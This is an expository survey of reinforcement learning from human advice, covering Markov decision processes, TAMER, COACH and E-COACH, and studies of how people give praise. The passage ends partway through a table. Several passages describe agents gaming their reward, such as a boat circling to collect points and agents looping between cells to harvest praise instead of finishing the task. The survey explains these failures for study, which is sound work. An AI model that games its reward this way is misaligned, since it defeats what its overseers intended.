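# Learning from human advice in reinforcement learning: methods and open problems

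## What human advice is and the learning process it enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring more of it. Researchers have used this method to train agents to play video games and control robots. It is attractive because the agent needs no further help once somebody has written down the reward. But the agent learns slowly, its experiments can be dangerous, and it will pursue the reward even when the reward is badly written.

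Human advice has long been used to address these problems. A person, the adviser, watches the agent and says "good", tells it what to do next, or takes the controls and demonstrates the task, and an algorithm uses that input to change the agent's behaviour. In experiments, a program often takes the person's place. Advice, in the broadest sense, is any input from an adviser that is meant to change what the agent learns or does.

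### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy.

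In a small example, five cells numbered 0 to 4 lie in a row. The agent starts in cell 0 and can move left or right, but a move left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 4 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one attempt). Every other move gives a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9.

The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards with each later reward multiplied by a higher power of γ. An agent that walks straight to cell 4 collects its reward on the fourth move, so its return from the start is 0.9³, or 0.729. An agent that arrives on the tenth move gets 0.9⁹, about 0.39. Without discounting, both returns would be 1, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the shorter route.

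The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. Subtracting V(s) from Q(s,a) gives the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. For the policy that always moves right, the corridor has these values:

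| Cell | V | Q, right | Q, left | Advantage of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.656 | −0.073 |
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.656 | −0.154 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.729 | −0.171 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.810 | −0.190 |

A step left from cell 3 wastes two moves, the step and the way back, and so multiplies the return by 0.81. A step left from cell 0 hits the wall and wastes only one. Values depend on the policy as well as on the corridor. If the agent chooses every move by tossing a coin, V(3) falls to about 0.71, and moving right in cell 3 has an advantage of 0.29. If the agent always moves right, the same move has an advantage of zero. A move's advantage therefore depends on the policy it is compared with, which matters a good deal when people praise or blame the agent.

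### Two ways to learn from reward

The agent does not know the table at the outset and must estimate it, or do without it. Q-learning estimates the action values directly. After each move from state s by action a, which pays reward r and leads to state s′, the agent makes this update:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The update adds the reward from the move to the discounted value of the best action a′ available in the next state, then shifts the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards that sum. The fraction α is the learning rate.

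Suppose all estimates start at zero, α is 0.5, and the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate, breaking ties at random. In the first episode, only the last move changes an estimate, raising Q(3, right) to 0.5. In the second, the step from cell 2 to cell 3 raises Q(2, right) to half of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. Q(1, right) rises above zero in the third episode and Q(0, right) only in the fourth, because the effect of the reward moves back one cell per episode.

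Policy-gradient methods skip the values and adjust the policy itself. The policy has numerical parameters θ, for instance a preference for each action in each state, which a function called softmax converts into probabilities by making each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its preference. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this family, plays out a whole episode and then applies, for every move in it,

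θ ← θ + α γᵗ G ∇ ln π(a|s)

Here G is the return from that move onwards, t is the number of moves made before it, and the last term is the direction in which the parameters must change to make the move more probable. The rule therefore makes every action taken more likely, in proportion to the return that came after it. In the corridor, one direct walk to cell 4 strengthens all four moves at once. But an episode of twenty moves also strengthens every useless step to the left in it, though more weakly (by a factor of 0.9¹⁹, about 0.14, against 0.73 for the direct walk). The useful moves become more likely than the useless ones only over many episodes.

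Actor-critic methods reduce this noise by learning a policy (the actor) and state values (the critic) together. After each move the agent computes the temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which shows whether the move turned out better or worse than the critic's estimate. The agent then makes the action more likely if the error is positive and less likely if it is negative. With the values in the table, a step left from cell 3 gives 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19, which equals the advantage of that move.

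### Why rare rewards make learning slow

All of these rules need experience, which the agent has to generate by exploring, that is, by trying actions that do not currently look best. Under the ε-greedy rule, it takes the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. It can also apply softmax to the action values, which makes higher-valued actions more probable but leaves every action possible. Plain softmax explores a lot. Even with the perfect values in the table, an agent in cell 3 would step left about 45% of the time, because 1 and 0.81 are close.

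Until an agent in the corridor first reaches the reward, it has no information to guide it and moves at random. It needs 20 moves on average to reach cell 4, though 4 would suffice. In a corridor ten times as long, the average is 1,640. Even this task is relatively easy, because a wrong move sets the agent back only one step. If every wrong move sent it back to cell 0, the average would be 30 moves in the short corridor and about 2.2 trillion in the long one.

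Practical problems lie between these cases. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) note in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that an agent may need millions of training samples to play one video game well. Collecting these samples in a simulator mostly takes computing time. A physical robot wears out as it collects them, and some of the actions it tries may break something.

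Even an agent that learns without advice depends on people. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, points out that a person chooses the states, actions and reward before the first episode starts. Too many actions slow the agent down, while too few may put the best behaviour out of its reach. A reward that seemed sensible may be highest for behaviour nobody wanted. Taylor's examples are a simulated bicycle that rides in circles and a boat that loops round collecting reward instead of finishing the course. Advice can therefore help an agent find a reward that is correct but rare, as in the corridor, or make up for a reward that is wrong or missing, which is harder.

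### The Advice Taker and the five steps

The idea of instructing a machine in this way is older than the field of reinforcement learning. In 1950, Alan Turing suggested that one might teach a machine as one teaches a child, by pointing things out and naming them. At a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958, John McCarthy presented the "advice taker", a proposed program that would solve problems by manipulating sentences in a formal language. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) describes a system based on logic, with no reward signal. Later researchers took from McCarthy the idea that a program could improve by being told something, without anyone rewriting its code.

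Around 1980 Frederick Hayes-Roth, Philip Klahr and David Mostow turned the thought into a procedure. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, a survey of the field, give it in five steps:

1. Request or receive the advice.
2. Convert it into an internal representation.
3. Convert that into a form the program can use.
4. Integrate the result with what the program already knows.
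5. Judge what the advice was worth.

The third step turned out to be a research problem in its own right. Much of the early work used the card game Hearts, in which players try to avoid winning tricks that contain penalty cards. It is sound advice not to lead a suit in which an opponent has no cards left. A program can represent this advice perfectly and still be unable to follow it, because it cannot see the opponents' cards. *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational* describes a system named BAR that rewrites such advice, through a series of transformations, into a procedure the player can carry out. The procedure may be only a rule of thumb, such as watching for opponents who have already failed to follow suit. BAR can turn the same advice into very different procedures depending on which transformations it applies, so there is no single correct translation.

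FOO, an earlier program, left much of the work to the adviser. According to the lecture notes *Example Learning System*, a person first had to write "avoid taking points" as an expression in the programming language LISP. FOO then unfolded "avoid" and "trick" into more basic terms until it reached something it could use in play. *Automated Advice Taking*, another page of the same notes, warns that at the fourth step new knowledge can duplicate or contradict what the program already holds.

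An agent in the corridor faces the same steps. Suppose somebody calls out "right" while the agent is in cell 2. The agent must register the call, map the word to one of its two moves, and decide whether the call applies only to cell 2 or to every cell. It must then change the reward, the values, the policy or just the next action, and at some point it should find out whether following the call helped. This last step is much easier in reinforcement learning than it was for the Hearts programs, because the agent can use the return to check the adviser for itself.

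Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, made the connection explicit with a Q-learning agent that accepted advice written in a simple programming language at any point during training. Good advice raised the agent's expected reward whether it came early or late, and the agent refined the advice through further learning. Najar and Chetouani observe that reinforcement learning systems tend to merge the last three steps into one process, which they call shaping. A designer can then easily leave out judging the advice, because it is no longer a separate step.

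### Kinds of advice

Papers use terms for human input inconsistently. "Feedback" sometimes means a judgment and sometimes a correction, and different papers have used "advice" for rules, explanations, constraints and praise. We can resolve most of this confusion by asking whether the input concerns what the agent has already done or what it should do, and whether the adviser judges behavior, names an action, or performs the task.

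| | About behaviour already past | About behaviour to come |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser judges | Evaluative feedback, comparison | A constraint, such as "never enter that area" |
| The adviser names an action | Corrective instruction | Action suggestion, if-then rule |
| The adviser performs | Corrective demonstration | Demonstration, intervention |

Evaluative feedback is a judgement of what the agent has just done, such as a button press for good or bad, a number between −1 and 1, or a spoken "bravo". A comparison states that one of two behaviours is better than the other. A corrective instruction gives more information than either, because in saying "you should have gone right" the adviser both rejects the move and gives the alternative. An action suggestion tells the agent which action to take before it acts. Najar and Chetouani treat it as the narrowest case of what they call guidance,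 in which the adviser picks out a few of the available actions as worth trying. A demonstration is a recording of the adviser performing the task. In an intervention, the adviser takes over while the agent is acting and later hands control back. Interventions don't fit neatly into the table because the adviser both performs the next actions and, by taking over, judges what the agent was doing.

Najar and Chetouani's own main distinction is between general and contextual advice. General advice contains everything needed to apply it, and the adviser can write it down before training begins. It may be a constraint on the whole task, an instruction of the form "if this, then do that", or a plan of action, such as a help page that lists which menus to click in which order. Contextual advice depends on the situation for part of its meaning. If the adviser calls out "right" when the agent is in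 cell 2, the agent has to infer from its position that the advice applies to cell 2. All feedback is contextual in this sense because each judgement applies to a particular moment, even when the adviser gives it afterwards while reviewing a recording.

Rules and contextual advice differ in who does the generalising. Someone who writes the rule "in any cell, move right" has decided where it applies and does not need to watch the agent. But writing good rules requires foreseeing the situations that will arise and knowing what the robot can sense and do, which few people outside the laboratory know. Contextual advice is much easier to give, because the adviser only has to see the situation and say one word. However, the agent must then guess whether the word applies to this cell, to similar cells or to all of them, and the adviser has to pay attention throughout. In a fast task, the situation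 may have changed before the adviser finishes speaking.

### Are demonstrations advice?

Najar and Chetouani do not count demonstrations as advice, which they define as signals that a teacher can communicate without carrying out the task. They point out that most researchers treat advice and demonstrations as distinct and complementary. A minority, including Maclin and Shavlik, have used the word "advice" more broadly.

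The narrow definition has some merit. Showing takes more work than telling, and it requires a person who can do the task and an interface for doing it. Showing also puts the person in control, as when someone moves a robot's arm, whereas a robot given an instruction may or may not carry it out.

Yet the survey's own discussion suggests that demonstrations and instructions differ little for the learner. Formally, a demonstration is a sequence of states and actions, and a written plan is the same kind of sequence without the states. Najar and Chetouani grant that steering a robot by joystick amounts to sending it a continuous stream of instructions. Both kinds of input are also difficult to translate into the agent's own actions. An agent that hears "turn left" must connect the words to one of its actions, and an agent that watches a human arm must connect the movement to its own body, which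 may not have the same joints.

The disagreement is about what the definition is for. An interface designer concerned about the user's workload has good reason to distinguish showing from telling. The wide sense is better for studying what an algorithm can do with a person's input and what happens when that input is wrong. Demonstrations change the same policy as praise and suggestions, many systems combine them, and bad demonstrations mislead the agent much as bad advice does.

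### From exploring alone to being controlled

The kinds of advice also differ in how much they leave the agent to discover. Najar and Chetouani arrange them on a scale from exploration to control. Each step toward control gives the person more say over the result but usually takes them more work.

At one end the agent learns alone from a predefined reward. Next comes evaluative feedback, from which the agent learns at once whether a move was right. It can stop searching once it finds the right move, but it still has to find it by trial. The benefit depends on the number of actions. In the corridor, "bad" is as informative as a correction because only one other move remains, whereas a robot with fifty possible actions would still have forty-nine to choose from. Comparisons, which the survey counts as a form of evaluative feedback, give even less information per answer because one verdict covers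 two whole stretches of behaviour. Corrective feedback removes the search for an alternative, although the agent must make the mistake before anyone can correct it.

Guidance comes before the agent makes a mistake. According to the survey, it only narrows what the agent tries, and the reward still determines what the agent learns from the consequences. Instructions have more influence because the algorithm can write them directly into the reward, the values or the policy. A demonstration has the most influence because it determines both what the agent learns from and what the robot does while the adviser controls it. An intervention gives the adviser the same control for as long as it lasts.

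Advisers differ in what they can give, so the scale should not be read as a ranking from worse to better. Zhang and colleagues stress that people can often judge a performance they could not produce, and some tasks are too hard for people to perform well. In Taylor's example, a pilot can demonstrate how to fly an aeroplane, while a layperson can still say which of two flights looked better. A person with limited mobility may find it easy to instruct a robot but impossible to move its arm. The task also matters, since quick and continuous adjustment is easier to show than to describe.

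The scale also depends on the adviser knowing the task. Najar and Chetouani describe signals towards the control end as more informative about the best policy, which is true only if the adviser is right. Suppose a confused adviser tells the agent in cell 2 to go left. If the suggestion affects only that move, the agent loses a little time and its value estimates still reflect what led to the reward. If the algorithm has written the suggestion into the policy, the error remains until enough experience or another adviser corrects it.

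## Praise and criticism: what "good" tells the learner

When an adviser says "good" after the agent steps right in the corridor, the agent learns very little. The word may assign the step a value, confirm that it was correct, or mean that it was better than what the agent usually does. Researchers have built algorithms on each of these interpretations. An algorithm that works with one kind of adviser can fail completely with another, even when all the praise is deserved.

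### Three readings of the same praise

Let f be the number the agent receives when the adviser reacts, such as +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three rules an adviser might use to choose f.

On the reward reading, f pays for the step itself, with no regard to what comes later:

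f(s,a) = R(s,a)

The agent has to look ahead for itself, by maximising the sum f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + … over all its future steps.

On the label reading, the adviser has a policy π* in mind and reports whether the action agrees with it:

f(s,a) = 1 if a = π*(s), otherwise 0

Here the adviser has already done the looking ahead, and the agent only has to repeat whatever earns a 1.

On the advantage reading, the adviser compares the action with the agent's own recent behaviour:

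f(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Both values belong to the agent's current policy, so praise for the same step shrinks as the agent learns to take it. In cell 2 of the corridor, the three rules give these numbers for an agent that still tosses a coin and for one that has learned always to move right:

| Adviser's rule | Coin-tosser steps right | Coin-tosser steps left | Trained agent steps right | Trained agent steps left |
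|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage | +0.17 | −0.17 | 0 | −0.17 |

An adviser who passes on the task's own reward gives no feedback throughout, because only entering cell 4 earns a reward. One who gives labels keeps praising the trained agent indefinitely. One who gives advantages stops praising it and gives feedback only if it makes a mistake.

Labels from a person will sometimes be wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe a method called Advise, by Griffith and colleagues, that makes a simple allowance for this. It assumes that each label is correct with probability C and counts Δ, the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. The agent then takes the action with probability

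C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If C, the probability that a label is correct, is 0.9, one "right" label gives a 0.9 probability that the action is right. Two "right" labels raise it to 0.99, while one "right" and one "wrong" leave it at 0.5. This is the simplest way to filter out wrong labels.

### When praise adds up to a loop

Suppose the adviser gives +1 for every step right and says nothing about steps left, and the agent treats this feedback as reward. With γ at 0.9, walking to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or 3.44, and then the episode ends. Stepping right and left forever earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + …, or 5.26. The best plan is to walk to cell 3, one step short of the goal, and then move back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever, for a total of 6.16. An agent that learns this plan has correctly maximised its reward, even though the adviser praised only correct steps.

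Criticism can fix this. If the adviser gives −1 for every step left, the loop earns only 0.53 and the agent walks to the goal. But the criticism has to be nearly as strong as the praise. If the penalty is less than about 0.71, the agent in cell 3 still gains by turning back. The adviser could also reserve a large reward for the goal, but it would have to exceed 4.7 at γ = 0.9 and about 50 at γ = 0.99, which few people pressing a "good" button would think of giving. Lowering γ below about 0.62 also works, because later praise then counts for so little that the agent prefers the single +1 for finishing.

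Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such a loop a positive circuit. The boat in Taylor's example was also caught in one, circling to collect a programmed reward. A programmer can rule out positive circuits by rewarding only changes in a score assigned to each state, as in potential-based shaping, but people do not give praise by that formula.

Knox and Stone counted the feedback of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to solve mountain car, a standard problem in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Forty-five gave more praise than criticism, and one gave equal amounts. This was true even of the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game, all of whom gave more praise than criticism.

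Knox and Stone then tested what this does to a far-sighted agent. They modelled the feedback of each of the 19 mountain-car advisers and had new agents learn from the models for 4,000 episodes at various discount factors. All 19 agents finished with the worst possible score at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. These agents were collecting more predicted praise than the ones that got up the hill. Some had climbed it well early on but lost the ability as they learned the value of the loop.

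The original advisers had trained short-sighted agents and may have adapted their feedback to them. So Knox and Stone also ran a live experiment with 42 people recruited online, who trained a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 cells. The robot's discount factor, γ, was randomly set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success fell steadily as γ rose, with a significant difference between the lowest and highest values (p = 0.0006). Thirty-five of the 42 people created at least one positive circuit. Many advisers tried to adapt, and when γ was 0.99 or 1, most gave more criticism than praise. This often failed to help, because half of the people who mainly criticised still left a positive circuit.

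One remedy is to set the discount factor γ low or to zero. Earlier researchers had already moved toward lower values without explaining why, often using 0.7 or 0.75 for human feedback, although values below 0.9 are rare for programmed rewards. With a low γ, the adviser must micromanage, because a short-sighted agent can learn which step to take in each cell but not that the water is the goal.

The other remedy keeps the agent far-sighted but makes the task continuing, so that reaching the goal sends the agent straight back to the start, where it can earn more praise. In the corridor, always moving right then earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 10 at γ = 0.9, so the loop, worth 5.26, is no longer the better choice. When Knox and Stone repeated the live experiment this way with 107 people, agents did about equally well at every γ below 1.

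The far-sighted agents had also learned more. Knox and Stone put an obstacle on the best route for agents that had mastered the task. Nine of the 19 trained at γ = 0.99 found another way to the water, while none of those trained below 0.9 did. So praise can convey a goal as well as a list of correct steps, if the agent looks far enough ahead.

This success depended on a very small world. The agent recomputed the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step, which is impossible in most tasks. When Knox and Stone switched to a method that mostly updates cells near the agent, as practical algorithms do, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. Their explanation is that every value starts at zero and praise raises the values of cells the agent has already visited, so those cells look better than the rest and the agent stays among them.

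### TAMER: predicting the adviser's reaction

The best-known algorithm for praise takes the short-sighted remedy all the way. It is called TAMER, for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, start from the observation that an attentive adviser has the long-term effects of an action in mind and reacts to it within a moment. If so, each reaction is already a verdict on a particular action. The agent needs only to learn a function Ĥ(s,a) that predicts the reaction, which is an ordinary regression problem. At every time step it does the following:

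1. It adds up the adviser's button presses since the last step to get f.
2. If f is not zero, it compares f with the prediction Ĥ(s,a) for the action it took and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
3. It observes the new state and takes the action with the highest predicted reaction.

In the corridor, one "good" after a step right in cell 3 raises Ĥ for that step above zero, and from then on the agent moves right whenever it is in cell 3. With an attentive adviser, a TAMER agent can learn to move right in all four cells in one episode, whereas Q-learning needed four episodes before the reward at the end affected the choice in cell 0. Positive circuits also cause no problem, because the agent never adds up future praise.

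It also needs no random exploration, as long as the adviser criticises. One "bad" for a step left lowers the prediction for that step below the prediction for the untried step right, so the agent switches. Knox and Stone found that this was enough in their tasks, but they note that it fails when the adviser does not know about some good actions.

The agent skips the update when f is zero because silence is ambiguous. The adviser may have looked away, or may have stopped training because the agent was already good enough. Treating silence as a score of zero would slowly erase what the agent had learned from earlier praise.

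Step 2 hides a difficulty, since people take time to react. In mountain car the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time someone presses a button the action they meant is several steps in the past. TAMER handles this with a probability distribution over the delay. The credit cᵢ for a past step is the probability that the reaction was aimed at it, and the credits sum to 1. For mountain car, Knox and Stone assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the press comes exactly at the end of a step, the last step gets no credit, the one before it 0.25, the next two back 0.375 each, and everything older nothing. The agent then corrects its model by the error

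f − Σ cᵢ Ĥ(sᵢ,aᵢ)

and each step shares in the correction according to its credit.

Nine people trained Tetris agents for the 2009 study and 19 trained mountain-car agents, pressing one key for good and another for bad. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared an average of 66 lines a game. Most of the other learning programs that Knox and Stone compared had learned nothing by that point. The advisers gave up soon afterwards, most by the fifth game, saying they could not get the agent to play any better. Programs that searched for a policy by themselves went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. For the first five episodes of mountain car, TAMER agents beat a version of a standard algorithm that Knox and Stone had tuned for longer training. After that, the two were level. The four advisers without a background in computer science did at least as well as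 the others.

These results come from practised advisers (the figures exclude their first attempts) and from simple models that used features the researchers had chosen by hand. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to tasks with far more complex states, using a deep neural network as the model. The advisers also performed the task themselves, and Zhang and colleagues report that the trained agent beat them, which is good evidence that people can teach a skill they don't have.

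### COACH: praise as a measure of improvement

Knox and Stone suspected from the start that people raise their standards as an agent improves, so they designed TAMER to let newer feedback override older feedback. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this suspicion directly. People recruited online trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Each participant was told beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples. Bad dogs ran straight through the green cells, alright dogs took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted path. After each step, the participant moved a slider between −50, for harsh punishment, and 50, for lavish praise.

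The dog was really a fixed program. It behaved as described for the first two episodes, then took the detour in the third for every participant. All participants therefore judged the same first step in that episode and differed only in what they had seen before it.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Median feedback | Mean feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +24 | +9.8 |
| Alright | −23.5 | −18.3 |
| Good | −18 | −10.8 |

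People praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. If their feedback were a label, it would have been the same in all three groups, because a label depends only on the step and the adviser's target. This is strong evidence against the view that feedback is purely a label.

The evidence for the advantage reading is weaker than MacGlashan and colleagues suggest. An "alright" dog that takes the detour for the third time is doing what it always does, so the advantage of its step is zero, yet people rated it at least as harshly as the dog that had got worse. They seem to have compared the dog both with its past behavior and with what they wanted, and to have grown tired of seeing the detour. Participants also knew from the instructions how good their dog was supposed to be, while an ordinary adviser has to work that out by watching.

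The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this finding, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), is very short. If people supply the advantage themselves, an actor-critic agent can drop the critic and use their number in place of the temporal-difference error:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ ln π(a|s)

Suppose an agent that chooses left or right by coin toss steps right in cell 2 and receives praise of 0.17. With α = 1 and a softmax policy, its probability of stepping right in that cell rises from 0.50 to 0.54. As this probability approaches 1, the advantage of stepping right approaches zero, so an adviser who follows the formula gradually stops giving feedback without having to declare that training is over.

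The same formula allows other techniques that animal trainers use. Feedback can be stronger for steps that matter more, and it can reward partial improvement. If the agent nearly always takes the worst of three actions, the second-best has a positive advantage and earns praise, but once the agent has learned to take the best action, the second-best has a negative advantage and earns criticism. An agent that treats feedback as fixed labels would see these as contradictory labels for the same action.

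MacGlashan and colleagues prove that COACH reaches a local optimum if the feedback f equals the advantage on average, or differs from it only by an amount that does not depend on the action. An adviser would have to know the agent's policy to meet this condition exactly, and as they point out, people can only estimate the policy by watching the agent.

To learn in real time, the agent assumes a fixed delay of d steps and applies each reaction to what it was doing d steps earlier. People usually react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event. A robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds takes 6 to 24 actions in that time, so no single value of d can be right for every reaction. The agent therefore keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions in which older ones fade by a factor λ at every step, and applies each reaction to the whole trace. The adviser can choose a short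 trace to comment on one moment or a long one to comment on a stretch of behaviour.

MacGlashan and colleagues used this version to teach five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, from noisy camera features that the adviser could not see. In one case they describe, TAMER unlearned a behaviour on the robot because the adviser had started giving less praise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) introduces Deep COACH, which learns from raw pixels in Minecraft.

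### Four algorithms, three kinds of adviser

Nobody can know in advance which rule an adviser will follow, so a good algorithm should work with all of them. Shah and colleagues examined COACH with this in mind and found that it gives late steps in an episode as much weight as early ones, when it should weight the step at time t by γᵗ. Without that factor, the agent behaves as if γ were 1. In their example, one path gives a reward of 4 and then 10, while the other gives 10 immediately. With γ at 0.5, the first path is worth only 9, so the agent should take the second, but COACH chooses the first because its undiscounted total is 14.

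Their corrected version, E-COACH (episodic COACH), restores the factor γᵗ and keeps a trace in which nothing fades, so that every reaction also goes to all the earlier steps of the episode. On average this produces the same change as REINFORCE, with human feedback in place of the reward. They compared it with Q-learning and with the original TAMER, which Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, had introduced a year before the fuller account. The results, from proofs, arguments and one simulation, were roughly these:

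| | Reward | Label | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| COACH | Ignores discounting | Ignores discounting | Should converge |
| E-COACH | Proof | Proof, if feedback never ends | Proof |
| TAMER | Fails | Works | Disputed |
| Q-learning | Proof | Works, if feedback never ends | Worked in the simulation, no proof |

TAMER fails with one-step rewards because it considers only the next reaction. In the corridor, an adviser giving these rewards reacts only when the agent enters cell 4, so the agent would learn nothing about cells 0 to 2. TAMER's performance with advantages is less clear. The action with the highest advantage is always the best one available, so a greedy agent should do well if its model keeps up as the advantages change. Shah and colleagues' simulated TAMER agent struggled to keep up, although they acknowledge that TAMER did well with advantages in experiments by MacGlashan and colleagues.

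E-COACH's proof for advantages uses the fact that the advantages in any state average to zero over the actions the policy takes there. The total feedback an agent can expect after the current step is therefore zero, which leaves only the feedback on the step itself. For the same reason, a positive circuit cannot arise, so an agent that habitually moves back and forth gets no net praise for it.

The proof for labels assumes that the feedback goes on for ever. Shah and colleagues argue that an agent which always matches the adviser's target collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, and that no other policy can do as well because every mismatch removes a term from this sum. But in the corridor the feedback stops at cell 4, so an agent that always matches the target loses every term after the fourth. An adviser who gives 1 for a step right and 0 for a step left follows the label rule exactly, yet that adviser's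 agent earned 3.44 by finishing and 5.26 by looping.

An agent does not have to find the loop by chance, because E-COACH's updates would push it away from the goal from the start. If the agent chooses left or right with equal probability, a step left from cell 3 leads on average to later praise worth 2.59, while a step right earns 1 and ends the episode. Left is also worth more than right in cell 2. The original COACH does better here if its trace is short, because each "good" then strengthens only the step it followed and silence changes nothing.

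Shah and colleagues tested the algorithms in a 10-by-10 grid, training ten agents of each kind for 150 episodes of at most 1,000 steps. E-COACH and Q-learning did well under all three rules, including labels. These results don't close the gap in the proof, because whether an agent gains by looping depends on the discount factor and the distance to the goal. Knox and Stone's mountain-car agents also seemed to do well until they had learned the value of looping.

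A designer who notices this gap can easily repair it by making the task continuing or by still giving the agent 1 per step after it reaches the goal. Labels of 0 for right and −1 for wrong also work in the corridor, since the agent then receives a penalty only when it departs from the target. Knox and Stone considered making all feedback negative but rejected the idea. It assumes that every way of ending an episode is a success. Where some endings are failures, an agent that receives only criticism may do best to fail quickly.

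### How people praise, criticise and say nothing

The choice between these algorithms should depend on how advisers behave, and the evidence on that is scattered. Thomaz and Breazeal had people train an agent in a simulated kitchen. According to Knox and Stone, 16 of the 18 participants in that study gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, when the agent was at its worst, and 69.8% of the feedback over all sessions was positive. Thomaz and Breazeal also found signs that people used the reward signal to guide the agent's next action as well as to judge its previous one. An algorithm that applies reward meant as guidance to the previous action will strengthen the wrong action. Thomaz and Breazeal therefore tried giving people a separate channel for suggesting actions. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) notes that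 performance improved further when people had this channel.

Shah and colleagues cite *People Teach with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho et al., 2019) as evidence that people rarely reward a learner at each step according to what that step is worth. If that is right, the reward reading is the least realistic of the three. It is also the reading an engineer gets by default when connecting a "good" button to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

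Silence is harder to interpret than praise, and TAMER and COACH both ignore it. Loftin and colleagues argued that it carries information once the agent knows the adviser's habits. Suppose an adviser praises 80% of correct steps and says nothing after 90% of wrong ones. If correct and wrong steps are equally common, a step met with silence is 4.5 times as likely to be wrong as correct. If the adviser instead scolds 80% of wrong steps and says nothing after 90% of correct ones, silence is equally strong evidence that the step was correct. Their algorithm infers the desired behaviour from both silence and feedback, and Li and colleagues report that it learned faster than algorithms that treat feedback as a number.

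People in several TAMER studies also gave a lot of feedback early in training and very little later. The advantage reading predicts this decline, but MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue would also explain it. Fatigue is a problem for any of these algorithms, because an agent that reaches a new part of the task late in training will get no feedback on it.

One response is to collect feedback that requires no effort from the adviser. Li and colleagues recorded the faces of 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, while the visitors pressed keys to give feedback to an agent learning to play a version of Super Mario. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the key presses from the faces. Its predictions were better for people who had been told that their expressions would count, because they exaggerated them. In a simulation, an agent could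 learn from the predicted feedback alone. But the visitors were also pressing keys, so the study does not show how well an agent would learn from people who could give feedback only with their faces.

*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews attempts to read the adviser's reaction from brain activity. When a person notices an error, electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds later, followed by a positive one at 200 to 500 milliseconds. The signal is largely involuntary and arrives about as fast as the quickest button press. But other brain activity and electrical noise obscure it, and it mainly indicates that something went wrong.

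Zhang and colleagues note that the kind of feedback people give varies with the task and the person, and that instructions can alter it. Knox and Stone would rather choose an algorithm that fits the feedback people give unprompted than instruct people to fit the algorithm, because some people may be unable to adapt even with practice. Their results support this, since many advisers turned to criticism and still left a loop in place.

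The agent's behaviour also influences the adviser, so designers can use it to get more feedback. In an experiment that Li and colleagues describe, Knox and colleagues deliberately made the agent behave worse whenever its adviser stopped giving feedback. The advisers then gave more feedback, but the agents ended up performing worse.

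## Adding advice to the reward, the values, the policy or the next action

TAMER and COACH learn from the adviser alone, even when the task has its own reward. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that human feedback and task reward complement each other. The task reward defines good behaviour, but it often comes late or rarely. People respond promptly and consider long-term effects, but they make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. An agent that receives both signals needs a rule for combining them, which determines how much harm a mistaken adviser can do.

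### Four entry points

Suppose the agent has a model Ĥ(s,a) that predicts the adviser's reaction, of the kind TAMER learns, and puts a weight w on it. Advice can then enter in four places:

| Advice changes | Name | Rule | What lasts after the advice stops |
|---|---|---|---|
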